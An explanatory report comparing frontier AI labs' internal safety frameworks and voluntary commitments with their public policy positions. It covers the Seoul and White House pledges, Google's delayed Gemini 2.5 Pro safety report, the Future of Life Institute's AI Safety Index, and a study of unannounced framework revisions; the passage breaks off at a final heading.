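# Consistency between AI labs' internal safety practices and their public governance positions

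## What is being compared, and what would count as a match?

A handful of companies, known in the field as AI labs or developers, train frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. The best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Each has written its own rules for when a model is too dangerous to release, made promises to governments, and taken positions on laws that would bind it. People have long disputed whether these rules, promises and positions are consistent with one another. Some of the dispute comes from comparing unlike things, such as a speech with a product launch, or last year's policy with this year's lobbying.

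### What a safety framework is

A safety framework is a company's published set of rules for judging whether a model is too dangerous to train, use or release, and what to do if it is. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since published one. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework. Much of the pressure to publish came from an intergovernmental summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to do so.

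Most frameworks work as a series of if-then rules. The company describes how a model might lead to disaster, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon. It sets a capability threshold, the level of skill at which that danger becomes serious, and tests its models against it. If a model crosses the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as filters on what users can obtain or tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Under the stricter frameworks, the company must hold back the release or stop development if the safeguards are not ready.

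OpenAI, for instance, uses two levels. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, whatever OpenAI plans to do with it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

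The frameworks differ widely in how much of this chain they contain. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve have safeguards at release and some provision for accountability. Nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting a release, and eight have conditions for halting development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the same twelve companies' documents against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, so the low totals matter less than one of the reasons for them, which is that companies attach phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" to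 their biggest decisions, including whether to pause. This wording makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept its word.

Frameworks began as voluntary documents, and many of the measures in them remain voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The EU's code of practice for AI models now expects its signatories to have a framework, and a California law requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. OpenAI (2026) now has a separate document for these legal duties and says that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond them. The distinction between required and voluntary practices matters for any test of consistency, because complying with a law is weak evidence of what a company would do without it.

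### Where companies take positions

A governance position is what a company asks lawmakers or international bodies to do. Companies express these positions to legislatures when they write letters about bills, testify at hearings and meet legislators' staff. They can also respond to government consultations, such as the one for the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which drew more than 8,000 submissions. Summits like the one in Seoul produce joint pledges. Trade groups lobby for many members at once, so it is hard to know which member wanted what. Companies and their executives can fund candidates and political committees, and chief executives describe the dangers of AI in interviews and essays.

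Companies do not always say the same thing in these channels. In a mid-2025 talk, *The White House AI Action Plan*, Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained that companies speak of massive risks on podcasts but of much smaller matters in Washington, where OpenAI had been promoting a tax credit for training ventilation engineers for data centres. Many companies also warned the White House about fragmented regulation. Brakel takes this as code for stopping the states from passing their own laws, while the companies present fragmentation as a real problem in itself. He admitted he was biased and did not say how many submissions gave this warning, so the talk is more useful for understanding the accusation than for proving it.

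### Practice, promise and position

A company's practice, promise and position can differ on outside testing, in which people from outside the company examine a model for dangerous abilities. A company's practice is what it does. METR, for example, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A company's promise is what it has told governments or the public it will do. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* commits the company to involving external parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves it plenty of discretion. A company's position is what it wants lawmakers to require of all companies, including itself. A company could let testers in every time while promising nothing and opposing a law on testing, or it could promise testing and support the law but never let testers in.

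Companies tend to write frameworks in the present tense, so readers can easily mistake a promise for a report of current practice. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may do more internally than it writes down, partly because detailed commitments expose it to legal liability, or it may do less. As an example of doing less, they cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (the customary public summary of a model's tests) although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

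That is a gap between what a company does and what it promised. A company that keeps every promise may still ask legislators for something inconsistent with its own conduct, whether stricter or more lenient.

A company may recommend stricter safety measures for its industry than it plans to adopt on its own. The July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table that lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. For models that could stand in for the scarce experts able to design new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider set of uses. Its recommendation for the industry is stricter and would probably require security good enough to stop even well-resourced attackers. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally,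 because if one developer paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) similarly states that a company's safety measures achieve less when its rivals have nothing comparable.

A company may also do more than it wants the law to require. In 2024 OpenAI already had a framework for testing its models, yet it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety protocols for the largest models. Its stated reason was that the federal government should set such rules.

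A company that advocates stricter rules than it follows may be suspected of taking a position that carries little risk, perhaps because the law is unlikely to pass. A company whose practices are stricter than the rules it advocates may be suspected of wanting to stay free to drop them.

### Norms that companies hold and norms that they display

Neither a match nor a mismatch shows why a company behaves as it does. An internalised norm is a rule that a company follows because its people and procedures treat it as binding, even when following it hurts the business or nobody is watching. A performed norm is one that the company displays to outsiders but that does not shape its decisions. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, and doing so needs separate tests. A publicised norm is not necessarily a performed one. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work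 with generative AI, distinguishes "ethics washing" from genuine action by whether a company turns its principles into regular practice.

Sociologists have long had an explanation for performed norms that doesn't assume bad faith. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its departments, policies and stated goals) from what its people do. They argued that many organisations adopt formal structures because society regards them as proper, whereas earlier theorists had assumed that organisations adopt them because they coordinate work well. An organisation gains legitimacy and resources by adopting these structures and looks negligent if it doesn't, whether or not they would help.

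The displayed rules often get in the way of the work, and enforcing them strictly would mainly create a public record of the organisation's inconsistency. So the organisation lets its work diverge from its rules, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. In their account, managers delegate the work to professionals and do not inspect it closely. Goals become vague and data on results become less visible. Hospitals, for example, treat patients and try to ignore cure rates. Inspection becomes ceremonial, and everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. Meyer and Rowan insist that this confidence is not fraudulent, since committed staff often work hard out of public view to make things come out right.

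Parts of this theory are easy to recognise in safety frameworks. The wording is often vague, and seven of the twelve documents that Stelling and colleagues scored earned zero for internal audit, though a lab may still conduct audits that its document doesn't mention. The theory fits best where results are hard to judge, as in schools. Customers can judge an AI lab's products for themselves, but its safety work is closer to the school case, because much of it aims to prevent disasters that have not happened, and success at that is very hard to see.

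The Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson extended the idea to organisations that face demands no single course of action could satisfy. *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (Brunsson, 1986) argues that such an organisation can talk to please one group, decide to please another and act to please a third. One Swedish city had money for only one large project. Before an election, its leading politicians put a school at the top of a list of 44 investments and campaigned on it. A few weeks after the election, they moved the school to next to last. The following year's budget contained four other projects, and the city carried out only one, a new town hall.

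This can happen without any individual being inconsistent, because different departments can produce the talk, the decisions and the products. AI labs could be divided in the same way, with safety researchers, product teams and government relations staff each doing their own jobs sincerely. Brakel aimed the 2025 talk partly at technical employees who might not know what their company's lobbyists did.

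Meyer and Rowan held that the rules an organization displays mostly don't affect its work. Brunsson also made a stronger claim, developed in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), that talk in one direction can make action in the opposite direction easier, because it keeps the support of people whom the action would otherwise offend. If that held for AI labs, a company's warnings about danger would help it build faster. To establish this, someone would have to show that the warnings let the company do things it otherwise couldn't have done, not just that its words and conduct differ.

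A company could do everything in its framework and still fall short of the framework's purpose. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. One is a gap between policy and practice, and the other is a gap between means and ends, in which an organisation follows its policy but the policy does not work. For example, a lab might run every test it promised but set the thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model, which would make it consistent but unsafe. Decoupling need not be permanent. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) studies ethics workers in technology companies who try to bring policies, practices and outcomes back together.

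### An illustration with made-up scores

Suppose someone scores a fictitious company on four norms. For practice, 0 means the company does not follow the norm, 1 means it follows it partly or occasionally, and 2 means it usually follows it. For advocacy, 0 means the company does not ask lawmakers to require the norm, 1 means it supports a weak or vague requirement, and 2 means it asks for a firm one. The gap is advocacy minus practice, so a positive number means the company advocates more than it practices.

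| Norm (illustration only) | Practice | Advocacy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Incident reporting | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pausing | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Whistleblower protection | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each norm needs its own verdict because an average can hide mismatches. The average gap in the table is (−2 + 0 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 0, the same as for a company that scored 1 for practice and 1 for advocacy on every norm. But the company in the table opens its models to outside testers without wanting a law on it, and wants a law on pausing without being ready to pause. Averaging the sizes of the gaps and ignoring their signs gives 1, which reveals a problem but not its direction.

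A gap of zero isn't necessarily good, either, since a company that scores 0 for both practice and advocacy is perfectly consistent. The scale is also crude. Silence and active opposition both count as 0 for advocacy, and one reader might give a pilot project with outside testers a 1 where another gives it a 2.

Comparing practice and advocacy from different dates can produce a false gap. Suppose the company neither practised nor advocated outside testing in 2024, and did both fully in 2026. Its gap was zero in each year, but a critic who compared its 2026 practice with its 2024 letters would find a gap of −2.

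A fair comparison states which text it used and when that text was in force, because companies' policies can change quickly. Anthropic lists nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of which took effect between February and July 2026. Version numbers also miss some changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of all twelve companies' frameworks and found nine files that companies had replaced with changed text at the same web address or under the same version label. Two of the nine changes were material.

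### What a mismatch does not prove

Suppose the scores are right, the dates line up and the gap is still there. Bad faith is one explanation among several.

The company may have changed its mind. Anthropic once committed to keeping its own models' risk at acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment and gave its reasons, so the change was open even if one thinks it was a mistake. GovAI judged that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company will not follow in practice, but said the net effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the changes and how other companies reacted.

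The company may also have failed through disorganisation. Reviewing its first year under its own policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques out of certain tests. It judged the risk minimal, and it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. A sceptic will notice that the company changed the rule to fit its own performance. Still, a company that cared only about appearances had little reason to publish a three-day delay, although admitting small failures also carries little risk.

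Research on other industries supports this caution. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that gaps between policy and practice arose for different reasons, even among firms under identical pressures. Where managers knew much more than outsiders, the gap was intentional and reflected what managers saw as their own interests. Where outsiders made competing demands, the gap was unplanned and depended on how far managers agreed about what was going on around them. Both conditions apply to AI labs, which know far more about their models than any legislator does and face competing demands from investors, customers, governments and safety advocates. The theory therefore gives no reason to presume either kind of gap in a given case.

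Finally, a company may object to a bill's drafting but not its aim. It might favour outside testing and still oppose a particular bill because of vague definitions, heavy penalties or the choice of regulator. But a company that wants no law at all may find it convenient to raise the same objections. It is therefore useful to check whether the company proposed amendments that would have kept the testing requirement, and what it did when a later bill met its objections.

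## Have companies done what they promised governments?

The leading AI labs made several rounds of promises to governments in 2023 and 2024. Seven companies signed a list of commitments at the White House in July 2023. That autumn, Google and others agreed to follow a G7 code of conduct, and four major developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in England to let the British government test their models before release. The Seoul pledges followed in May 2024. All of these commitments are voluntary, and no law enforces them. The White House set up no way to check whether companies kept the commitments on its list, so academics, journalists and campaigners did the checking.

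The early signs were poor. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in late April 2024, nearly six months after Bletchley, that three of the four developers had not yet given the access they had promised.

### The White House commitments, to the end of 2024

The most thorough check on the White House list comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They studied all 16 signatories: the first seven, eight more that signed in September 2023, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. Each company made the same eight commitments:

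- have people inside and outside the company attack its models in search of flaws, known as red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and other companies
- protect model weights
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on what its models can do, what they can't, and how safe they are
- research AI's risks to society
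- put AI to work on problems such as climate change and cancer

The White House text seldom makes clear what would count as keeping one of these promises, so the researchers split it into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Weight security, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, making 480 judgements each. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers gave a point only if the company's own publications, up to December 31, 2024, contained enough evidence. They ignored leaks and press reports, so each company had some control over its own score.

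The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and they averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. The July 2023 signatories did better than the September group, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the commitments were a better fit for the way the July companies already worked. If so, a high score is weak evidence that signing changed what a company did. The researchers recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

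Weight security had the lowest average score, 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9% in one place, but only the lower figure fits the individual companies' scores.) Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, got zero. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that a company left its weights unguarded. The companies had promised to protect their weights, not to describe how, and a detailed description might help a thief. Some signatories also largely don't develop models. Still, for each of the three indicators, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have said more without much risk.

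For some of the other commitments, a company's silence is stronger evidence that it broke its promise. Rewards for reporting flaws work only if outsiders know about them, yet eight companies scored zero on that commitment and the average score was 34%. A company that stays silent also breaks its commitment to report publicly. Even OpenAI lost two points on public reporting, for how it reported its model's limitations and suitable uses.

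Some of the points are also weak evidence that companies kept their promises. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. All 16 got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let government testers examine their models. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues knew about this contradiction but gave the point because the White House had never defined what protecting children required.

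The scores cover only what companies had made public by the end of 2024.

### Who kept the Seoul promise

The Seoul pledge is easier to check because companies promised a specific document by a set deadline. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the 16 companies that signed on May 21, 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Their safety frameworks were due by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

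*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in full by the policy database AGORA, commits companies to setting thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They must not develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds. They must be open about how they carry all this out, unless openness would add to the risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing risks, so a company that involves no outsiders could comply by saying so.

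By December 2025, ten of the original 16 signatories had published a framework. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu as signatories that had not. Yet Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman had said on the day of signing that the company looked forward to discussing its safety framework at the French summit. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. Of the four companies that METR counts as joining the pledge later, Magic and Nvidia had published frameworks by then, and 01.AI and MiniMax had not.

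Some of the companies that published frameworks did so late. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported just after the Paris summit that most of the 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not delivered everything they promised. By that strict test, a company could publish a framework on time and still fail by leaving out one element. But xAI also missed the deadline. METR still listed xAI's framework as a draft in March 2025, and the finished version is dated August 20, six months late. The draft did at least give outsiders something to criticise. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain why, but it makes no such allowance for the deadline.

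By mid-2026 Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published a framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute notes that Chinese companies take their cues mainly from state regulations and technical standards, and may have less reason to make voluntary commitments. That helps to explain why Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed, and because they didn't sign, they have broken no promise. It is less of an excuse for Z.ai, which did sign. It doesn't excuse Mistral, which is French and has since also signed the EU's code of practice, which expects a framework too.

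### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented dispute over a promise to governments concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model on March 25, 2025, and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no safety report alongside it. In the White House commitments, Google had agreed to publish reports, including safety evaluation results, on all major releases more powerful than the state of the art. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly met that threshold.

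On April 2 a Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, said the model card would come when the product properly launched, because this release was "experimental". But as TIME later pointed out, Google had already opened the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

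The model card appeared on April 16, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety tests. One AI governance expert called its information "meager" in Fortune, and Google told the magazine that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google said it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after general release, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. On April 28 Google added a 17-page document with results of specific evaluations. It reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them. A longer report followed in late June.

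In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The signatories wanted Google to count a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and disclose who the outside testers are and when they ran their tests. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body.

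Whether Google broke its word depends on which promise one reads. The Seoul text sets no date for reporting on a particular model, and neither do the passages that Nolan and Kahn quote from the White House and G7 documents. Google can therefore argue that a late report still meets its commitments, but this is a weak defence, because such a report is meant to let outsiders judge a model that people are using, and hundreds of millions of people had been able to use this one for weeks before the report came out. The "experimental" label is an even weaker defence, because reporting duties don't mean much if a company can avoid them by calling a mass release an experiment.

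Google had promised to explain how outsiders take part in assessing its models, yet in April it did not answer when journalists asked whether the British institute had tested this one. In August it told TIME that the institute, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had all received the model, but that the institute got it only after the public release. Google's statement that such checks are part of its "development process" is accurate only if development continues after release. However, the Seoul text asks companies only to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and doesn't require government testing before release, so the late access was probably not a breach. Google's months without answering are harder to reconcile with the text.

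Other companies also published safety reports that were late or brief, or published none. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. It said that it had tested the tool rigorously. Nolan describes Meta's model card for Llama 4 as about as brief as Google's first one. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". The wording of the White House commitments supports OpenAI on this point, because the version it signed covered only models more powerful than the industry's current frontier, and OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. Joseph Miller, PauseAI's British director, said that the group had noticed other apparent violations and chose Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

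### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest recent comparison of the companies. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that might escape human control), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sent each company a survey, which five completed. Seven outside reviewers, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Robert Trager of Oxford, graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

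| Company | Overall grade (score) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D− |
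| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D− |

Small differences between these grades mean little. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, and the institute's text gives its grade as a C+ in one place. Since the winter 2025 edition, xAI has fallen from D to F and Meta has risen from D to D+, but the institute added two indicators and one reviewer between the editions.

A company can also get a low grade without having broken a promise. The institute blurred this distinction in its press release for the winter edition, Cumming (2025), *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. The title refers to commitments, but the text criticizes companies for falling short of "emerging global standards", which they may never have promised to meet. Most of the indicators measure how good the reviewers think a company's practices are, and only a few cover undertakings to governments. On the Seoul pledge,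 the institute lists Anthropic and Meta as having put most of their frameworks into practice, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still working on it. For Anthropic, at least, this is based on the company's own answer to the survey. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have filed the voluntary reports that go with the G7 code, while Meta, Mistral and xAI have not, although all three are based in G7 countries.

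One of the institute's main findings is that leaders' statements about safety go further than their companies' conduct at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Their public messages diverge from how the companies do business and what they want from lawmakers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change, but Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told the Paris summit that the biggest risk could be missing out. The reviewers found the company "largely uncooperative on policy". Elon Musk warned a jury in 2026 that AI "could kill us all", while xAI says little about extreme risks and takes no position on most bills. For OpenAI, the reviewers pointed mainly to its shifting positions on state laws.

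These gaps differ in kind. Hassabis and Pichai have different jobs, and a company whose subsidiary voices concern while its parent lobbies looks a lot like Brunsson's divided organisation, in which nobody need be insincere. Musk leads xAI himself, so that explanation doesn't work for him. The institute also describes the leaders' messages as "reassuring", which is an odd word for Hassabis's and Musk's warnings. By the same test, Anthropic arguably belongs on the list too. The institute's own evidence sheets describe the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive growing sharper while the company weakened its promise to stop unilaterally, as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also done.

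The institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*), so it is not a neutral judge. Several of its reviewers share its concerns. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the US, and one reviewer, Sneha Revanur, heads Encode, which also campaigns for regulation. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It publishes the evidence they saw, but not their individual grades.

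The indicators also reflect the institute's advocacy. One is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The indicators have no fixed weights, so readers can't tell how much either counted. Neither seems to have had much effect, since Z.ai got a D for information sharing even though its chief executive signed the statement and the company completed the survey.

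Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open-source developers. It publishes its models' weights, so businesses can add the safety controls they need, and it thinks it is dangerous for a handful of companies to decide privately what is safe for everyone. The objection is partly fair. One indicator measures whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it, which is very hard for a company that releases the weights. But this doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a safety framework. Meta was releasing open models when it signed the Seoul pledge, and it published one.

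A deeper problem is that the index, like the White House study, depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The institute admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. On weight security, Wang and colleagues gave a zero when a company published nothing adequate, while the institute decided that it could not assess how companies protect their weights and left the question out. A government can't learn from either project how hard it would be to steal a frontier model.

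## Do companies keep their own safety rules, or rewrite them?

A company that writes its own safety framework can also rewrite it, although California law and the EU's code of practice now expect some explanation. A lab breaks its rules only when it acts against the version in force at the time, so it can do something an earlier version forbade without breaking them. People can debate whether a change was wise if the lab points it out, but otherwise only someone who compares the two versions line by line is likely to notice it.

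Clear breaches are hard to establish from outside. xAI's release of Grok 4 without the promised model card is one, and Anthropic's late round of evaluations is a minor one that the company reported itself. Another xAI case is harder to classify. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 had specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the ones for cyber capabilities. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out, as Stelling and colleagues point out. xAI had labelled the February text a draft, so it arguably broke no rule. But it dropped a threshold a month after releasing a model that had exceeded it, which gives little reason for confidence in its later thresholds.

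Companies sometimes rewrite their own safety rules, and they don't always disclose the changes. Until April 2026, Meta's framework ruled out releasing a model that reached its "high" risk level. The new framework allows release if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate, and Meta states this plainly in its changelog. OpenAI promised in its first framework to "continue to enable external research and government access". Its second, from April 2025, only leaves room for outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog covers the difference. Both examples come from Zhu, whose study is the first systematic attempt to count such changes.

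### Counting unannounced changes

Zhu collected the twelve companies' frameworks and whatever each company had published about its revisions. Only seven had issued more than one numbered or dated version: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions from these seven companies. A commitment here is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, whether the wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may".

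Each commitment in the older version was kept, strengthened, weakened, dropped or moved to another document, and the newer version could add new ones. Zhu counted a change as material if it went beyond rewording and altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a test result.

Zhu classified each material change by what someone would learn from reading only the company's own account of the revision. A change was announced if the reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction, partly announced if the company named the general subject but didn't make clear what had happened to it, and silent if the company didn't name even the subject.

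Many changes fell into the middle group. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to be progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In September 2025 it replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. A reader of the announcement would learn that the definitions had changed, but probably not that the 2x figure was gone. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It now promises to do so at least every twelve months, a change its changelog describes as "adjusting" the schedule to fit regulatory obligations.

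The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a company's account does not identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways:

- Strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) / all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent changes / all material changes

Microsoft's February 2026 revision had 21 material changes. Microsoft announced 3, partly announced 5 and did not announce the other 13. Its rate of unannounced changes is (13 + 5) / 21 = 0.86 on the strict count, which includes the partly announced changes, and 13 / 21 = 0.62 on the lenient count, which excludes them.

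### What the companies left out

Eight of the twelve revisions came with the company's own account of the changes. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 64% were not mentioned in the accounts on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. The table below adds up Zhu's counts for each company. Its last column covers only changes to existing commitments and shows how many weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework.

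| Company | Revisions traced | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakened, removed or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Anthropic | 2 | 165 | 62% | 24% | 88% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 59 | 63% | 27% | 59% |
| Meta | 1 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Naver | 1 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| xAI | 4 | 88 | no account | no account | 65% |

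xAI has no rate because it published nothing about what it had changed in any of its four revisions. That is the worst result in the table, not a missing one. In June 2026, for example, xAI dropped a numerical limit on how often its models could give dishonest answers in a standard test, and put a general statement about acceptable risk in its place.

The table is somewhat unfair to Anthropic. Zhu left five other revisions out of the totals because Anthropic published redlines (marked-up copies that show every edit) for them. Zhu traced one of these redlines as a check and found that it marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's shorter written summaries did not identify two of them.

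Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally in version 3.0, its largest revision, and explained that decision at length. But it did not publish a redline, and its account of the revision left out 27 of the 86 material changes and only partly announced another 31. One of the 27 removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

A long explanation of a revision is evidently not always complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long. Google DeepMind explained its April 2026 revision in 358 words, arranged as six items, and had the lowest strict rate of the eight revisions, at 48%. Across the eight, the rate tended to fall as the number of separate items rose and was much less closely related to length, though eight cases are too few to be sure of either pattern.

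Zhu found two material changes in files that had been replaced without a new version label, both in one Meta document re-uploaded by late March 2025. Meta had deleted the words "match or" from its description of the models its framework covered, so the framework no longer covered a model that equalled the frontier without exceeding it. Meta had also reworded the condition that would stop a release.

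### Are companies quieter about weakening their rules?

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Companies also added 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. Together, the new and strengthened commitments slightly outnumber the 230, so the 75% figure does not measure how much the frameworks weakened overall. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it was both strengthened and weakened, but excluding those cases only lowers the share to 70%. None of these counts measures how much each commitment mattered.

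More troubling, companies were less likely to identify weakenings than strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision was the best of the eight overall but had one of the widest gaps. Its account identified eight of the ten strengthenings and none of the six weakenings.

Zhu considers two explanations. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger launch decision, argued that specialisation prevents any part of an organisation from seeing the whole. That could cause a changelog to omit changes, but it should omit those that strengthen rules as well as those that weaken them. Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling predicts that companies will say less about the changes that look bad, which is what Zhu found.

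The evidence for decoupling is weaker than it first looks, though. On the lenient reading, which requires only that a company mention the subject of a change, the gap nearly disappears, with 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings undisclosed. Companies were still vaguer about what they had changed when they weakened a rule. That might be spin, but Zhu raises the possibility that the people who write changelogs are proud of the new parts.

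### How far to trust the numbers

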